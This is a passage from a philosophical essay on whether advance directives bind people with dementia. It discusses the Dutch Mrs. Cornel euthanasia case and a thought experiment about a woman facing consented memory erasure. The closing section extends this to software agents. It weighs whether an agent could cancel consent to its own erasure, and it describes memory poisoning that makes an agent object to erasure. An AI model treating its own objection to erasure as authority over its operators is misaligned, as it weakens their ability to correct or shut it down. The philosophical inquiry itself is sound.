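Patients who adopt new convictions are a harder problem for Jaworska. Suppose a man who had been a quiet Methodist all his life now campaigns for a sect and wants to give it his savings. He can explain what is good about it, and he argues back when his children object. He seems to meet her 1999 definition, so his new values should have authority over his old ones. Most people would hesitate to accept that, and Jongsma's complaint that the disease has dictated the change is stronger here than in Alzheimer's, where forgetting mostly leaves people with fewer values. Jaworska could deny that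 he values the sect if he no longer feels ashamed when he falls short, or if no argument could make him reconsider. But if he feels shame and listens to arguments, she seems to have no way to treat him differently from an ordinary convert.

### What relatives notice

In 2015, Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols published a study of what makes people with brain diseases seem like the same person to their relatives. As Gligorov and Langston summarise it, such judgments depend mainly on whether someone keeps widely shared moral beliefs, such as that murder is wrong, and less on memory, other personality traits and ordinary preferences. Gligorov and Langston conclude that people with frontotemporal dementia are more likely to lose their sense of self than people with Alzheimer's.

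This fits the way families talk. A daughter whose father forgets her name may say that he is still Dad, and she may stop saying it if he becomes cruel. But she is judging how familiar he seems to her, which depends partly on what she cares about in a father, rather than what he values. He might have become impulsive and be acting against values he still holds. Researchers also find systematic differences between patients' ratings of their own quality of life and their relatives' ratings of it.

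Studying shared moral beliefs also doesn't show whether a patient has kept the values behind her directive. Nearly everyone thinks murder is wrong, before dementia and usually during it. People write directives because of values that vary from person to person, such as independence, privacy or the wish to be no trouble to their children. A patient could lose all of these and still seem entirely herself to her family because she is as kind as ever.

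Gligorov and Langston start from the patient's own view of which traits matter most to her, though they think judgments about oneself and about others both depend mainly on shared moral beliefs. K.R.'s case shows that a patient and her family can disagree about whether she has changed. K.R. still had the same idea of herself and went on describing the woman she had been, while her family thought she had changed dramatically.

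The authors suggest that a doctor could decide whether a directive applies by judging how similar the patient's present self is to the earlier one. This would give directives more force in Alzheimer's than in frontotemporal dementia. Oddly, if a man foresaw that he might become callous and left instructions for that situation, becoming callous would weaken them. Even in Alzheimer's, finding that the patient is still herself would do little to settle whether her directive applies, because the same person can come to value different things.

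Relatives are still the best source for what a patient has said and done. If Ms. Bell has told her daughter Claire on three different days that nice things should go to people who will use them, and has once given away something she would have liked to keep, Claire should write that down. A surrogate would learn more about Ms. Bell's values from that record than from Claire's opinion on whether her mother is still herself.

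## When patients resist what they once requested

In 2016 a Dutch geriatrician, Marinou Arends, had to decide whether to end the life of a 74-year-old woman with severe dementia, who had asked for euthanasia in writing but now gave conflicting answers. Wijsbek and Nys (2022), in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, call the woman Mrs. Cornel, a pseudonym. Arends carried out the request and became the first doctor tried on a charge of breaking the Dutch euthanasia act, which took effect in 2002.

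Under the act, a doctor who meets six requirements of due care may end a patient's life. The two most important are that the patient's request is voluntary and well considered, and that the patient is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. A written request can replace a spoken one if the patient can no longer express her will.

### What Mrs. Cornel wrote and what she said later

Mrs. Cornel's mother had spent twelve years in a nursing home with dementia, and two of her brothers had died of Alzheimer's. She wrote her directive in 2012, soon after her diagnosis. *Oordeel 2016-85*, the decision of the regional committee that reviewed her death (Regionale Toetsingscommissie Euthanasie), reproduces the Dutch text. In it she asked for euthanasia when she could no longer live at home with her husband and still had some decision-making capacity. In 2015 she replaced this with a request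 for euthanasia "when I myself think the time is ripe", and added that she trusted it would happen "at my request".

Both versions suggest that she expected to ask for death herself when the time came. Wijsbek and Nys obscure this by translating the 2012 condition, *wilsbekwaam*, as "passably conscious", when it is the ordinary Dutch word for having decision-making capacity. But they explain the 2015 wording well. The Dutch medical association still required patients to confirm such requests, and a geriatrician had told her so. She had also signed a standard form accepting that a doctor might act on the request even though she might have changed her mind if fully conscious. Her family doctor remembered her insisting that she would want euthanasia if she had to enter a nursing home.

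A few months before Mrs. Cornel's death, the family doctor explained to her what euthanasia was, and she said she didn't want it. When her husband reminded her that she would soon have to go into a nursing home, she said perhaps she would want it then. The doctor explained that she would get an injection and not wake up, and she again thought this went too far. The doctor concluded that she no longer had the capacity to decide about euthanasia.

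She entered the nursing home in March 2016. She had worked with young children all her life and now directed the other residents as if they were her pupils. When they ignored her and staff intervened, she hit and bit the staff. At night she banged on doors, looking for her husband. Wijsbek and Nys report that she told staff about twenty times a day that she wanted to die. Yet several times, when Arends asked whether she wanted to die, she gave answers such as "Not yet, it's not so bad yet!"

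Arends consulted two independent doctors, who both supported euthanasia. The second had doubts at first, because Mrs. Cornel seemed cheerful and content when he met her. Recordings of her at other times and accounts of her distress whenever her husband left persuaded him that she was suffering unbearably.

### The sedative and the struggle

On the last morning, the family drank coffee with Mrs. Cornel in her room, and she talked about going out for a meal with them that afternoon. Arends had put a sedative, Dormicum, in her cup without telling her, because she expected Mrs. Cornel to refuse it if asked and wanted to prevent a struggle. Forty-five minutes later Mrs. Cornel was still awake, so Arends injected a second dose, and Mrs. Cornel disliked the needle.

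Once Mrs. Cornel was drowsy, an ambulance nurse inserted an IV line, which took two attempts, and Mrs. Cornel drew back slightly. When Arends began to inject the drug that would put her into a coma, Mrs. Cornel tried to sit up. Her family held her while Arends quickly injected the rest.

Arends wrote in her report that the patient had resisted physically. She later told the review committee that "startle reaction" would have been an equally good description. Mrs. Cornel had looked at the infusion with frightened eyes and tried to pull her hands back, probably wondering what was happening. Arends hadn't considered at the time whether this could mean Mrs. Cornel didn't want euthanasia. She added that she would have continued even if Mrs. Cornel had said she didn't want to die, because a patient without capacity could no longer express a relevant will.

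The committee accepted that Mrs. Cornel was suffering unbearably but found that Arends had broken two other requirements. It thought the directive could mean either that Mrs. Cornel would ask for death herself or that the directive would count as her request. Since a mistake would be irreversible, it chose the narrower reading. It also thought Arends had acted wrongly by secretly sedating her to prevent her from resisting, and by continuing when she resisted anyway.

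### How the courts reasoned

The Centraal Tuchtcollege (2019), the appeal tribunal for medical discipline, records that a lower tribunal reprimanded Arends in July 2018 after a complaint from the health inspectorate. The appeal tribunal reduced the reprimand to a warning. According to a letter to parliament, *Brief van de ministers van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport* (Ministerie van VWS, 2020), the appeal tribunal accepted that Mrs. Cornel's movement might have been a startle or a physical response, but held that Arends should at least have tried to discuss with her what was going to happen.

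Prosecutors meanwhile charged Arends with ending a life on request or, alternatively, with murder. A district court acquitted her in 2019. It found no legal rule requiring a doctor to ask a patient without capacity to confirm her earlier wish, and thought such a rule would be unreasonable. The prosecutors didn't appeal, but the procurator general took the criminal and disciplinary cases to the Supreme Court so that it could clarify the law.

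In April 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the acquittal. Its *Summary, conclusion* (2020) sets out the requirements. The patient must have specifically asked for death if advanced dementia left her unable to express her will. Doctors may look beyond her wording to work out what she meant, and they may sedate her first if she might behave unpredictably. But they may not go ahead if her words or behaviour show that her actual condition isn't the one she had in mind. *Hoge Raad spreekt zich uit* (2020), a note on the ruling by the law firm VBK, describes such signs as clear statements or consistent behaviour, so a single sudden movement would rarely be enough.

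The court also set aside the disciplinary warning, but this gave Arends no formal relief. The Dutch Supreme Court's *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia* (2020) explains that such a ruling guides later cases but leaves the original decision in force for the people involved.

The review committees then rewrote their guidance. Under the Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie's *Inlegvel EuthanasieCode 2018*, a patient may revoke her directive by objecting while she can still make a decision on the matter. A later objection can't revoke it, but her doctor must consider what the objection reveals about her condition and her suffering. The doctor doesn't have to ask whether she now wants to live or die.

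This is close to Dworkin's principle of precedent autonomy, but the committees add a condition that he doesn't. The patient must be in the situation she described and, in her doctor's careful judgment, must also be suffering unbearably now. A Dutch doctor therefore couldn't lawfully kill Margo while she was enjoying her life, however clearly she had asked for it.

Such cases are rare. Members of the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, cited 427 reported cases of euthanasia for people with dementia in 2024. A written request replaced a spoken one in six of them, according to data that were still incomplete. In January 2026, the Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie, the regional review committees, updated a few points of their guidance in the *EuthanasieCode* (2026). A government list in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the official gazette, includes a proposal by the parties D66 and Volt to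 stop treating euthanasia by doctors as a crime. Consultation closed in November 2025.

### What Dworkin and Jaworska would need to know

Dworkin would first need to know what Mrs. Cornel had decided. If she wanted euthanasia only when she asked for it herself, she had made no decision about being killed after she could no longer ask. Her family and doctors would then have been completing her life for her in a way they thought fitting, which precedent autonomy doesn't cover.

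He would also need to know when she lost the capacity to cancel her decision. Arends could say only that this happened sometime in the last year of her life. If Mrs. Cornel could still direct her own life when she told her family doctor that euthanasia went too far, she may have changed her mind in the way Dworkin respects. The family doctor's finding doesn't quite settle this, because it concerned one subject and Dworkin asks about a general ability. Still, she reversed her answer twice in one conversation, each time in response to the last thing she heard, so she had probably lost that ability too.

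If so, nothing she did on the last morning could change what Dworkin thinks her autonomy required. He would still allow a doctor to stop because continuing would be inhumane. Wijsbek and Nys, unlike Dworkin, distinguish killing a patient from letting her die. Nobody has a right to be killed by a doctor, so a doctor who declines doesn't violate the patient's autonomy, but treating a patient against her will does. On this view, Margo's refusal of antibiotics has a force that Mrs. Cornel's request for death never had.

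Jaworska would need to know what Mrs. Cornel valued in her last weeks. When staff found that she had soiled another resident's room, she hurried away, confused and ashamed. She also seemed to feel responsible for the other residents. These are signs of valuing, though nobody seems to have asked her for reasons or checked whether she could reconsider. She almost certainly met Jaworska's lower threshold, because she cared about her husband, even if she sometimes mistook other people for him.

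This wouldn't necessarily have been a reason to keep her alive. According to Arends, Mrs. Cornel found life acceptable as long as her husband and daughter were there and could take her on long walks, but her husband wasn't well enough to do so. A surrogate following Jaworska would have looked hard for other ways to give her company. If there were none, what she cared about might have given her little reason to keep living, and her misery would have counted in favour of death.

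Her answer "Not yet, it's not so bad yet!" is harder to dismiss. It sounds like a judgment that her life was still worth living, which she had reserved for herself in 2015. But it may have been a habit, because when she visited her family doctor in earlier years, she always said she was fine and then looked to her husband for confirmation. Arends could have asked what would make things bad enough. An answer about her husband or her work with the "children" would have been much better evidence that she still valued something than another yes or no.

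### Reflex, preference and value

Patients can resist for different reasons. A sleeping person may pull her hand away from a pin by reflex, without wanting anything. A frightened patient may want the needle out of her arm, and she can have that preference without knowing what the needle is for. Someone who says she doesn't want to die because she wants to see her granddaughter grow up is expressing a value.

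Mrs. Cornel's attempt to sit up may have been a reflex. The drug can cause pain and dizziness, and Wijsbek and Nys report that an anaesthetist later confirmed Arends's interpretation. But if Mrs. Cornel looked at the infusion in fear and tried to pull her hands away, it is hard to believe that she wanted nothing. The review committee pointed out that a patient who can't decide about euthanasia may still have wishes about a needle.

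Mrs. Cornel's movement couldn't have expressed a view about dying, because nobody had told her that she was about to die. This doesn't help Arends much, since Arends had kept it from her. For the same reason, if Mrs. Cornel had lain still, nobody could have taken that as agreement.

The doctor had a reason to improve the sedation if the patient's resistance was a reflex, and a reason to stop and comfort the patient if it was a preference. Wanting the needle out would not show that the patient wanted to live, but for Shiffrin even that preference would be an exercise of will that deserves some respect. On Jaworska's 1999 account, only a value could displace the directive, and a doctor holding a syringe can't investigate the patient's values in a few seconds.

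### Quebec's rule on refusal

Quebec gives much more weight to refusal. The province amended its Act respecting end-of-life care in 2023. Since 30 October 2024, people with a serious and incurable illness that will lead to incapacity have been able to request medical aid in dying in advance. With a clinician's help, a person describes in detail the symptoms that should later lead clinicians to consider acting on her request. They may act on it only if she repeatedly shows those symptoms and appears to be suffering unbearably. They must respect any refusal she shows, even though she no longer has capacity.

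Canada's federal Criminal Code has a more detailed rule for a narrower group. People who already qualify for an assisted death and have arranged a date can waive the usual final consent if they may lose capacity before then. A clinician may not rely on the waiver if the person shows refusal or resistance by words, sounds or gestures. Involuntary responses to contact don't count, but a single real refusal permanently invalidates the waiver. When Quebec's advance requests began, the Code made no provision for them, so clinicians there relied on provincial prosecutors' promise not to charge anyone who followed the Quebec act.

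Mrs. Cornel's case would probably have ended differently under Quebec's rule. According to Wijsbek and Nys, Arends asked Mrs. Cornel three times whether to help her die, and she never said yes. Once she looked bewildered and said this would be going too far. A Dutch doctor may treat such an answer as evidence about the patient's condition and still proceed, but a clinician in Quebec could hardly treat it as anything but a refusal.

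### Why protect a refusal that may not express a value?

Quebec's rule resembles Jaworska's view but differs from it in two ways. It covers patients who can no longer value or care about anything, for whom she would consult their earlier values. It also gives special force only to refusals, whereas Jaworska would give weight to a patient without capacity saying that she wants to die, if she says so because of something she still values.

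A legislator could support the rule while thinking that Dworkin was right about autonomy. Values are hard to assess at the bedside, and the people assessing them may be exhausted relatives, or doctors who met the patient after she had lost most of her speech. *That was just your life* adds that stereotypes of dementia affect how others judge what a patient wants and can do. A doctor who expects confusion may not recognize a reason when the patient gives one. The doctor can reconsider next week if she wrongly stops, but not if she wrongly continues. Holding down a struggling patient is also a terrible thing to ask of a family, and the Dutch committee thought that doctors must avoid even the appearance of coercion.

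The rule has a serious drawback, because a patient may suffer for years after a refusal she didn't understand. Mrs. Cornel had dreaded this. Others who dread it may decide to die earlier, while they can still ask for themselves, and lose months or years they would have enjoyed. The federal exception for involuntary responses reduces this problem a little, but someone still has to judge whether a response is a reflex or expresses a preference.

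A rule that protects refusal must also give patients a chance to refuse. If a clinician may hide a sedative in a patient's coffee before anyone has spoken to her, the rule protects only patients whose sedation fails. Clinicians would have to tell her what they plan to do, in words she might follow, and watch how she responds over several days. Some patients would understand nothing and become upset, which is why the Dutch committees don't require the conversation when meaningful communication is impossible. But Mrs. Cornel could still say "not yet", and it would have been worth finding out what she meant.

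## Whether an agent that keeps its values can cancel its earlier consent to erasure

Dementia tends to damage memory, reasoning and values together, so real cases seldom show which loss takes away a person's authority over her own treatment. In an invented case, a person can lose one of these and keep the others.

Nora spent ten years helping people hide from violent relatives, and she knew hundreds of secret addresses. When some of the relatives began looking for her, she agreed to a two-part procedure that nobody can perform on humans today. The first part, in January, would remove every memory of her own life. Because traces of the addresses might survive in her habits and associations, a final erasure in March would remove everything else she had learned, including her values and character, leaving her body alive with nothing of her old mind.

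It is now February. Nora remembers nothing from before January, but she learns and remembers new things normally. She still thinks people should protect anyone in danger, and she argues as well as she ever did. The staff have told her what they plan for March and that she agreed to it, but not why. She says she doesn't want it done.

Suppose, as Dworkin and Jaworska would, that Nora is the same individual throughout. None of the philosophers discusses her, so the verdicts below are inferences from their views. The closest case is Franklin-Hall's woman with total amnesia, but he considers only what is good for her. The table also covers what would follow if the January procedure had damaged Nora's reasoning, her values or both.

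| What Nora keeps | Dworkin | Jaworska | Shiffrin | Franklin-Hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values and reasoning | Her objection cancels the consent, unless seeing her life as a whole takes memory | Her objection cancels the consent | Her objection cancels the consent | Her present judgment counts, but she should first hear why she consented |
| Values only | The consent stands | Do what her present values favour, which may not be what she asks for | Her objection prevails | Weigh both; the consent may be the better guide to her values |
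| Reasoning only | The consent probably stands | Her objection prevails if it comes from something she cares about | Her objection prevails | Her old values still count, alongside what she wants now |
| Neither | The consent stands | As above, though caring is harder to detect | Stop, if she is exercising her will | Her old values still count, alongside her comfort |

### When Nora still reasons well

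Nora's objection would cancel her consent on Dworkin's view, though one might expect him to hold her to it. He lets people cancel an earlier decision while they are still in charge of their lives, as the competent Jehovah's Witness does when he cancels his document by pleading for blood. Nora seems to be in charge of her life, since her choices are stable and fit the character she had before January. She doesn't know why she consented, but missing one important fact is different from losing the general ability to direct a life, and competent people may decide badly.

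The ability Dworkin describes includes seeing each decision in the context of "an overall life", and Nora can't remember hers. If this requires autobiographical memory, she lost the ability in January, and her consent would stand despite her good arguments in February.

There are good reasons to doubt that Nora needs to remember her own life. She can learn about it from letters, colleagues and her diary, much as everyone learns about their infancy. Some people with profound amnesia still know what they are like. In a note, Franklin-Hall interprets Dworkin as holding that a life has integrity when someone lives by her current view of what is fitting for it, given how she has lived so far. On that reading, Nora has to know how she has lived, and other people can tell her. She also has the lasting capacity that Dworkin requires, since she could make a plan in February and carry it out in May,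 unlike a patient who forgets the plan by lunchtime.

Dworkin could reply that Nora might judge the woman in the diary as she would judge a stranger in a biography, without any sense that this past was hers. But she might also read about the families she hid, feel proud, and want to go on with that sort of work. She would then have connected her past to her future well enough to make decisions about both. If Dworkin insisted on recollection, he would have to say that a woman who wakes from an accident with no memories but an otherwise healthy mind has no right to refuse an operation, which hardly anyone would accept. So Nora probably keeps her standing on Dworkin's terms, although he never said whether a view of one's whole life requires memory.

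Jaworska reaches the same verdict more directly. Her test in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is whether a person can still value, and Nora can. If Nora had changed her mind in December, with all her memories intact, her objection would have had the same authority as it has now.

On Jaworska's view, Nora's authority comes from her capacity to value, which the procedure left intact. She therefore retains her standing rather than gaining it by forgetting, and the staff can't treat her as less of an agent than the woman who signed. The view doesn't imply that forgetting an agreement releases someone from it, which would mean that a man who couldn't remember borrowing money owed nothing.

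Yet Nora differs from Jaworska's patients because she still holds the value behind her consent. The patient who once prized independence and now values only her family has lost the value behind her directive. Nora agreed to the erasure because she thought people should protect those in danger, and she still thinks so. Her objection therefore can't be justified just by saying that newer values replace older ones, and she may not know what her own values require here.

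Nora's case is easiest to make on Shiffrin's view, which requires her to have only a will, and she plainly has one. She doesn't need values or a view of her whole life.

### If the procedure had damaged her reasoning or her values

Suppose Nora still thinks people should protect those in danger, but can't follow an explanation with more than one step. Dworkin would probably say she has lost the capacity to cancel her consent. Her consent would also be a better example of precedent autonomy than Margo's directive, because Nora described the exact situation she is now in and did so only weeks ago.

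Jaworska would have a surrogate start from what Nora values now, but like the man who wants a truck, Nora may be asking for something that endangers what she values. A surrogate could then approve the final erasure against her objection, without relying on her earlier consent. This would be a surprising use of a view meant to protect people like her. But the final erasure would destroy every value the surrogate is trying to serve, while the truck would cost the man only money. The surrogate would therefore need strong evidence that the families' safety matters more to Nora than going on living. Her consent is some evidence of this, since she gave it when she had the same values and could compare the two.

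Franklin-Hall points out in a note that someone may hold rigidly to her convictions after losing the ability to reflect on the grounds for them. Others may then give those convictions less weight, if it seems that she would have applied them with more nuance before she was impaired. The point fits this Nora well, since she might keep repeating that nobody should ever be destroyed and be unable to consider whether she would make an exception for herself. Her earlier consent could be the better guide to a value she still holds.

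In the reverse case, Nora can follow any argument about the addresses, but nothing seems good or bad to her, not even the families' safety. She says she would rather not have the erasure. For Dworkin, autonomy lets people live by their convictions, and this Nora has none, so her earlier consent probably stands. He would have to be sure that she had lost the ability to form convictions, because he also protects people who have that ability and waste it.

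Franklin-Hall would probably agree that her old values still count, as he thinks Mr. Amato's do. A woman who can define danger but feels nothing about it has lost the ability to hold her earlier belief that the families deserve protection, but she hasn't revised it.

On Jaworska's later account, this Nora keeps her standing if she still cares about anything, such as a nurse she has grown fond of. If she cares about nothing, her surrogate would look to her earlier values. Jaworska thinks survival can outweigh even an earlier interest in one's life story. But Nora consented to erasure in order to keep other people alive, and it is much less clear that her own survival outweighs theirs.

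If Nora had lost both abilities, she might object only by pulling away when the staff brought in the equipment. Shiffrin would give this some authority, provided it was an act of will and not a reflex. But Nora might be refusing the equipment without having any attitude toward the erasure.

### A changed value or a forgotten reason

The version of Nora who keeps both her values and her reasoning knows less than the staff about why she consented. The obvious remedy is to tell her. If she then readily agrees that they should go ahead, she had only forgotten a reason. If she understands the danger to the families and still refuses, she has made a new decision knowing about the old one.

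Such a refusal wouldn't prove that her values had changed. She might doubt that any trace of the addresses survives, or think that the families could move again. She might also have kept her values and corrected a prediction. Before January she may have expected a life without memories to be so empty that she would lose little by giving up the rest, but now she finds that she likes it. The argument of *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives* about legitimate changes of preference seems to apply to Nora too, and more easily, because she can say what she has learned.

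A reason for consenting can also stop applying without anybody forgetting it. Suppose Nora had consented because her memories tormented her, and had wanted the final erasure in case the January procedure didn't fully relieve her. She now sleeps well. If the staff told her why she had consented, she could truthfully answer that the reason no longer applies.

If the staff tell Nora what she used to know, she has to take their word for it, and they may have their own reasons for wanting the erasure. A recording of herself explaining the decision would help, though she might wonder whether someone had pressured her into making it. The staff can tell her that children are in hiding but not where, because the procedure was meant to protect the addresses, and she can't check the story without putting the children at risk.

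Even if Nora believes every word, the reason may not move her as it once did. In December she had met these families and remembered how frightened they were, but by February she has only a paragraph about them. Franklin-Hall would require her to appreciate the reason as well as understand it. People respond to the danger of strangers all the time, and Nora can too, although a sceptic might doubt that anyone can appreciate such a reason from a paragraph. She no longer knows the families personally, but that is a smaller loss than being unable to see why anyone would protect them.

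So telling Nora would settle a good deal if she can reason. If she still refused after a few weeks of reading and asking questions, it would be hard to maintain that she refused only because of a gap in her memory. Telling her would settle very little if she can't follow an explanation, since neither her agreement nor her refusal would show that she had considered the reason.

### Binding herself in advance

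Suppose Nora had written in December, "I will object in February because I won't remember the children. Ignore me." This is a Ulysses contract, in which someone asks others to hold her to her present intentions even if she later tries to back out. Ordinary consent only gives others permission, and a competent person can normally withdraw it.

The extra sentence would probably make no difference to Dworkin, since the Jehovah's Witness made the same kind of request. If Nora is competent in February, she can cancel hers too.

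Franklin-Hall (2023), in *Binding the Self*, proposes instead that a person has authority to make such a contract only insofar as her will when she signs is better than her later will at expressing the values still attributable to her by then. Nora has kept her values, and in December she knew what was at stake, so her earlier decision may express her February values better than her February objection does. On this condition, keeping her values makes the contract harder to escape. If she had reconsidered them and come to think that nobody owes strangers such a sacrifice, the contract would express values she no longer had.

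But the earlier decision has an advantage only while Nora is ignorant. Once someone has told her about the families, she has the same values, most of the same information and some experience of the life she would be giving up. If she still objects, it is hard to see how her decision in December could express her values better. On this inference, the contract gives the staff a reason to explain themselves to Nora before anyone releases her from it, but no reason to withhold the facts from her. Franklin-Hall's condition is also only necessary, so enforcing a contract that meets it could still be wrong.

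The question is hardest when nobody can safely tell Nora anything. The case for holding her to her contract is then strongest, but abuse is also easiest, because an institution could remove someone's memories and then claim that the reasons for the next step were secret. Nora could have reduced this risk by naming a friend who knew the reasons and had the power to stop the procedure if those reasons no longer applied.

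*Binding Future Selves* (2014), an article on contract law, argues against privileging the later self. It holds that people's sense of their lives as continuing stories is a reason to enforce their agreements. Nora might have seen the final erasure as the way to finish her life's work. But people who break a contract usually have to pay compensation, and courts rarely force them to perform a personal service, so contract law is a poor model for doing something irreversible to someone who objects. And if we let people commit themselves out of respect for their agency, the same respect is a reason to let them reconsider.

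Sebo (2014) argues in *The Just Soul* that a person's "day self" and "night self" can be separate units of moral concern even when they are continuous in body, mind and life story. This is because they can be in the circumstances of justice with each other, which roughly means that their aims conflict and they need fair terms for living together. If he is right, self-binding has limits, and the earlier Nora couldn't dispose of the present one as freely as she could dispose of her own furniture, even though they are one person. The earlier and present Nora agree about the families but disagree about her survival, which matters enough to raise questions of fairness.

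### Reasons that never depended on consent

The families were already in danger when Nora consented, and her consent gave the staff permission to act on that danger. If she withdraws it, the staff lose that permission, but the families are still in danger.

Nora may also have promised the families that she would go through with the erasure. A promise gives its recipients a claim that normally only they can waive. Nora could presumably release herself from a promise made only to herself, but she can't release herself from a promise to someone else by objecting or by forgetting that she made it. The families might still release her if they learned that she wanted to live.

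Neither the danger nor the promise shows that the staff may proceed by force. Public health officials sometimes confine a person with a dangerous infection against her will, but almost nobody thinks they may kill her. The final erasure is much closer to killing than to confinement, because nothing that Nora values or remembers would survive it. The staff would have to show that they couldn't protect the families by moving them or by hiding Nora. A narrower step, such as removing a single surviving address, would be easier to justify. Franklin-Hall and Hawkins both confine themselves to what is good for the patient, so even if Nora's case succeeded completely under their theories, that wouldn't decide what the staff should do. If the staff went ahead for the families' sake, they should say so and not claim to be carrying out Nora's wishes.

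### Software agents

Some software agents can lose their memories in much the way Nora does. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) survey agents that are built on large language models and keep records between sessions. These records can include past events, users' preferences, unfinished tasks, permissions and consent. They are often stored outside the model, so an operator can delete them without changing the trained model. But Ding and colleagues explain that nobody can remove a fact from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, the way one removes a row from a database.

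Suppose a software agent had arranged the families' moves, and its operator deleted its records in January and planned to erase the model in March. If the model's tendencies to protect people and to reason about danger came from training, they would survive the deletion. The agent would then resemble the Nora who keeps both her values and her reasoning, and Jaworska's argument would apply to it, but only if such tendencies amount to valuing or caring, which is disputed. The survey by Ding and colleagues doesn't settle the dispute, because the "preferences" it discusses are mainly records of what users want, and an agent can store those without wanting anything.

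An agent's records and its model aren't always separate, either. Ding and colleagues describe systems that write experience into small additional sets of weights as the agent runs, so deleting the stored records would leave some of what the agent had learned. Deletion from the store can also be incomplete. Some systems "forget" by giving old records a lower priority, and the right query can still retrieve them. Others delete the record a user can see but leave summaries made from it. Of the 435 works in the survey, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and only 66 with forgetting it. Before concluding that an agent had forgotten why it consented, someone would have to check that no summary still contained the reason.

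If the operator kept a separate log of the agent's decisions, it could easily tell the agent why it had consented, but a log detailed enough to explain the consent might preserve the information that the erasure was supposed to remove. Engram, one system in the survey, marks outdated facts as invalid and never deletes them. That makes it easier to reconstruct why an agent did something, but it would not protect the families' addresses.

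Operators also have reasons to erase records regardless of whether the agent agrees. A user may ask them to delete her data, as any of the families might. An attacker may use one ordinary session to plant a false record that changes the agent's behaviour much later. Ding and colleagues call this poisoning. If such a record caused the agent to object to erasure, the operator would have to remove it and ask the agent again.
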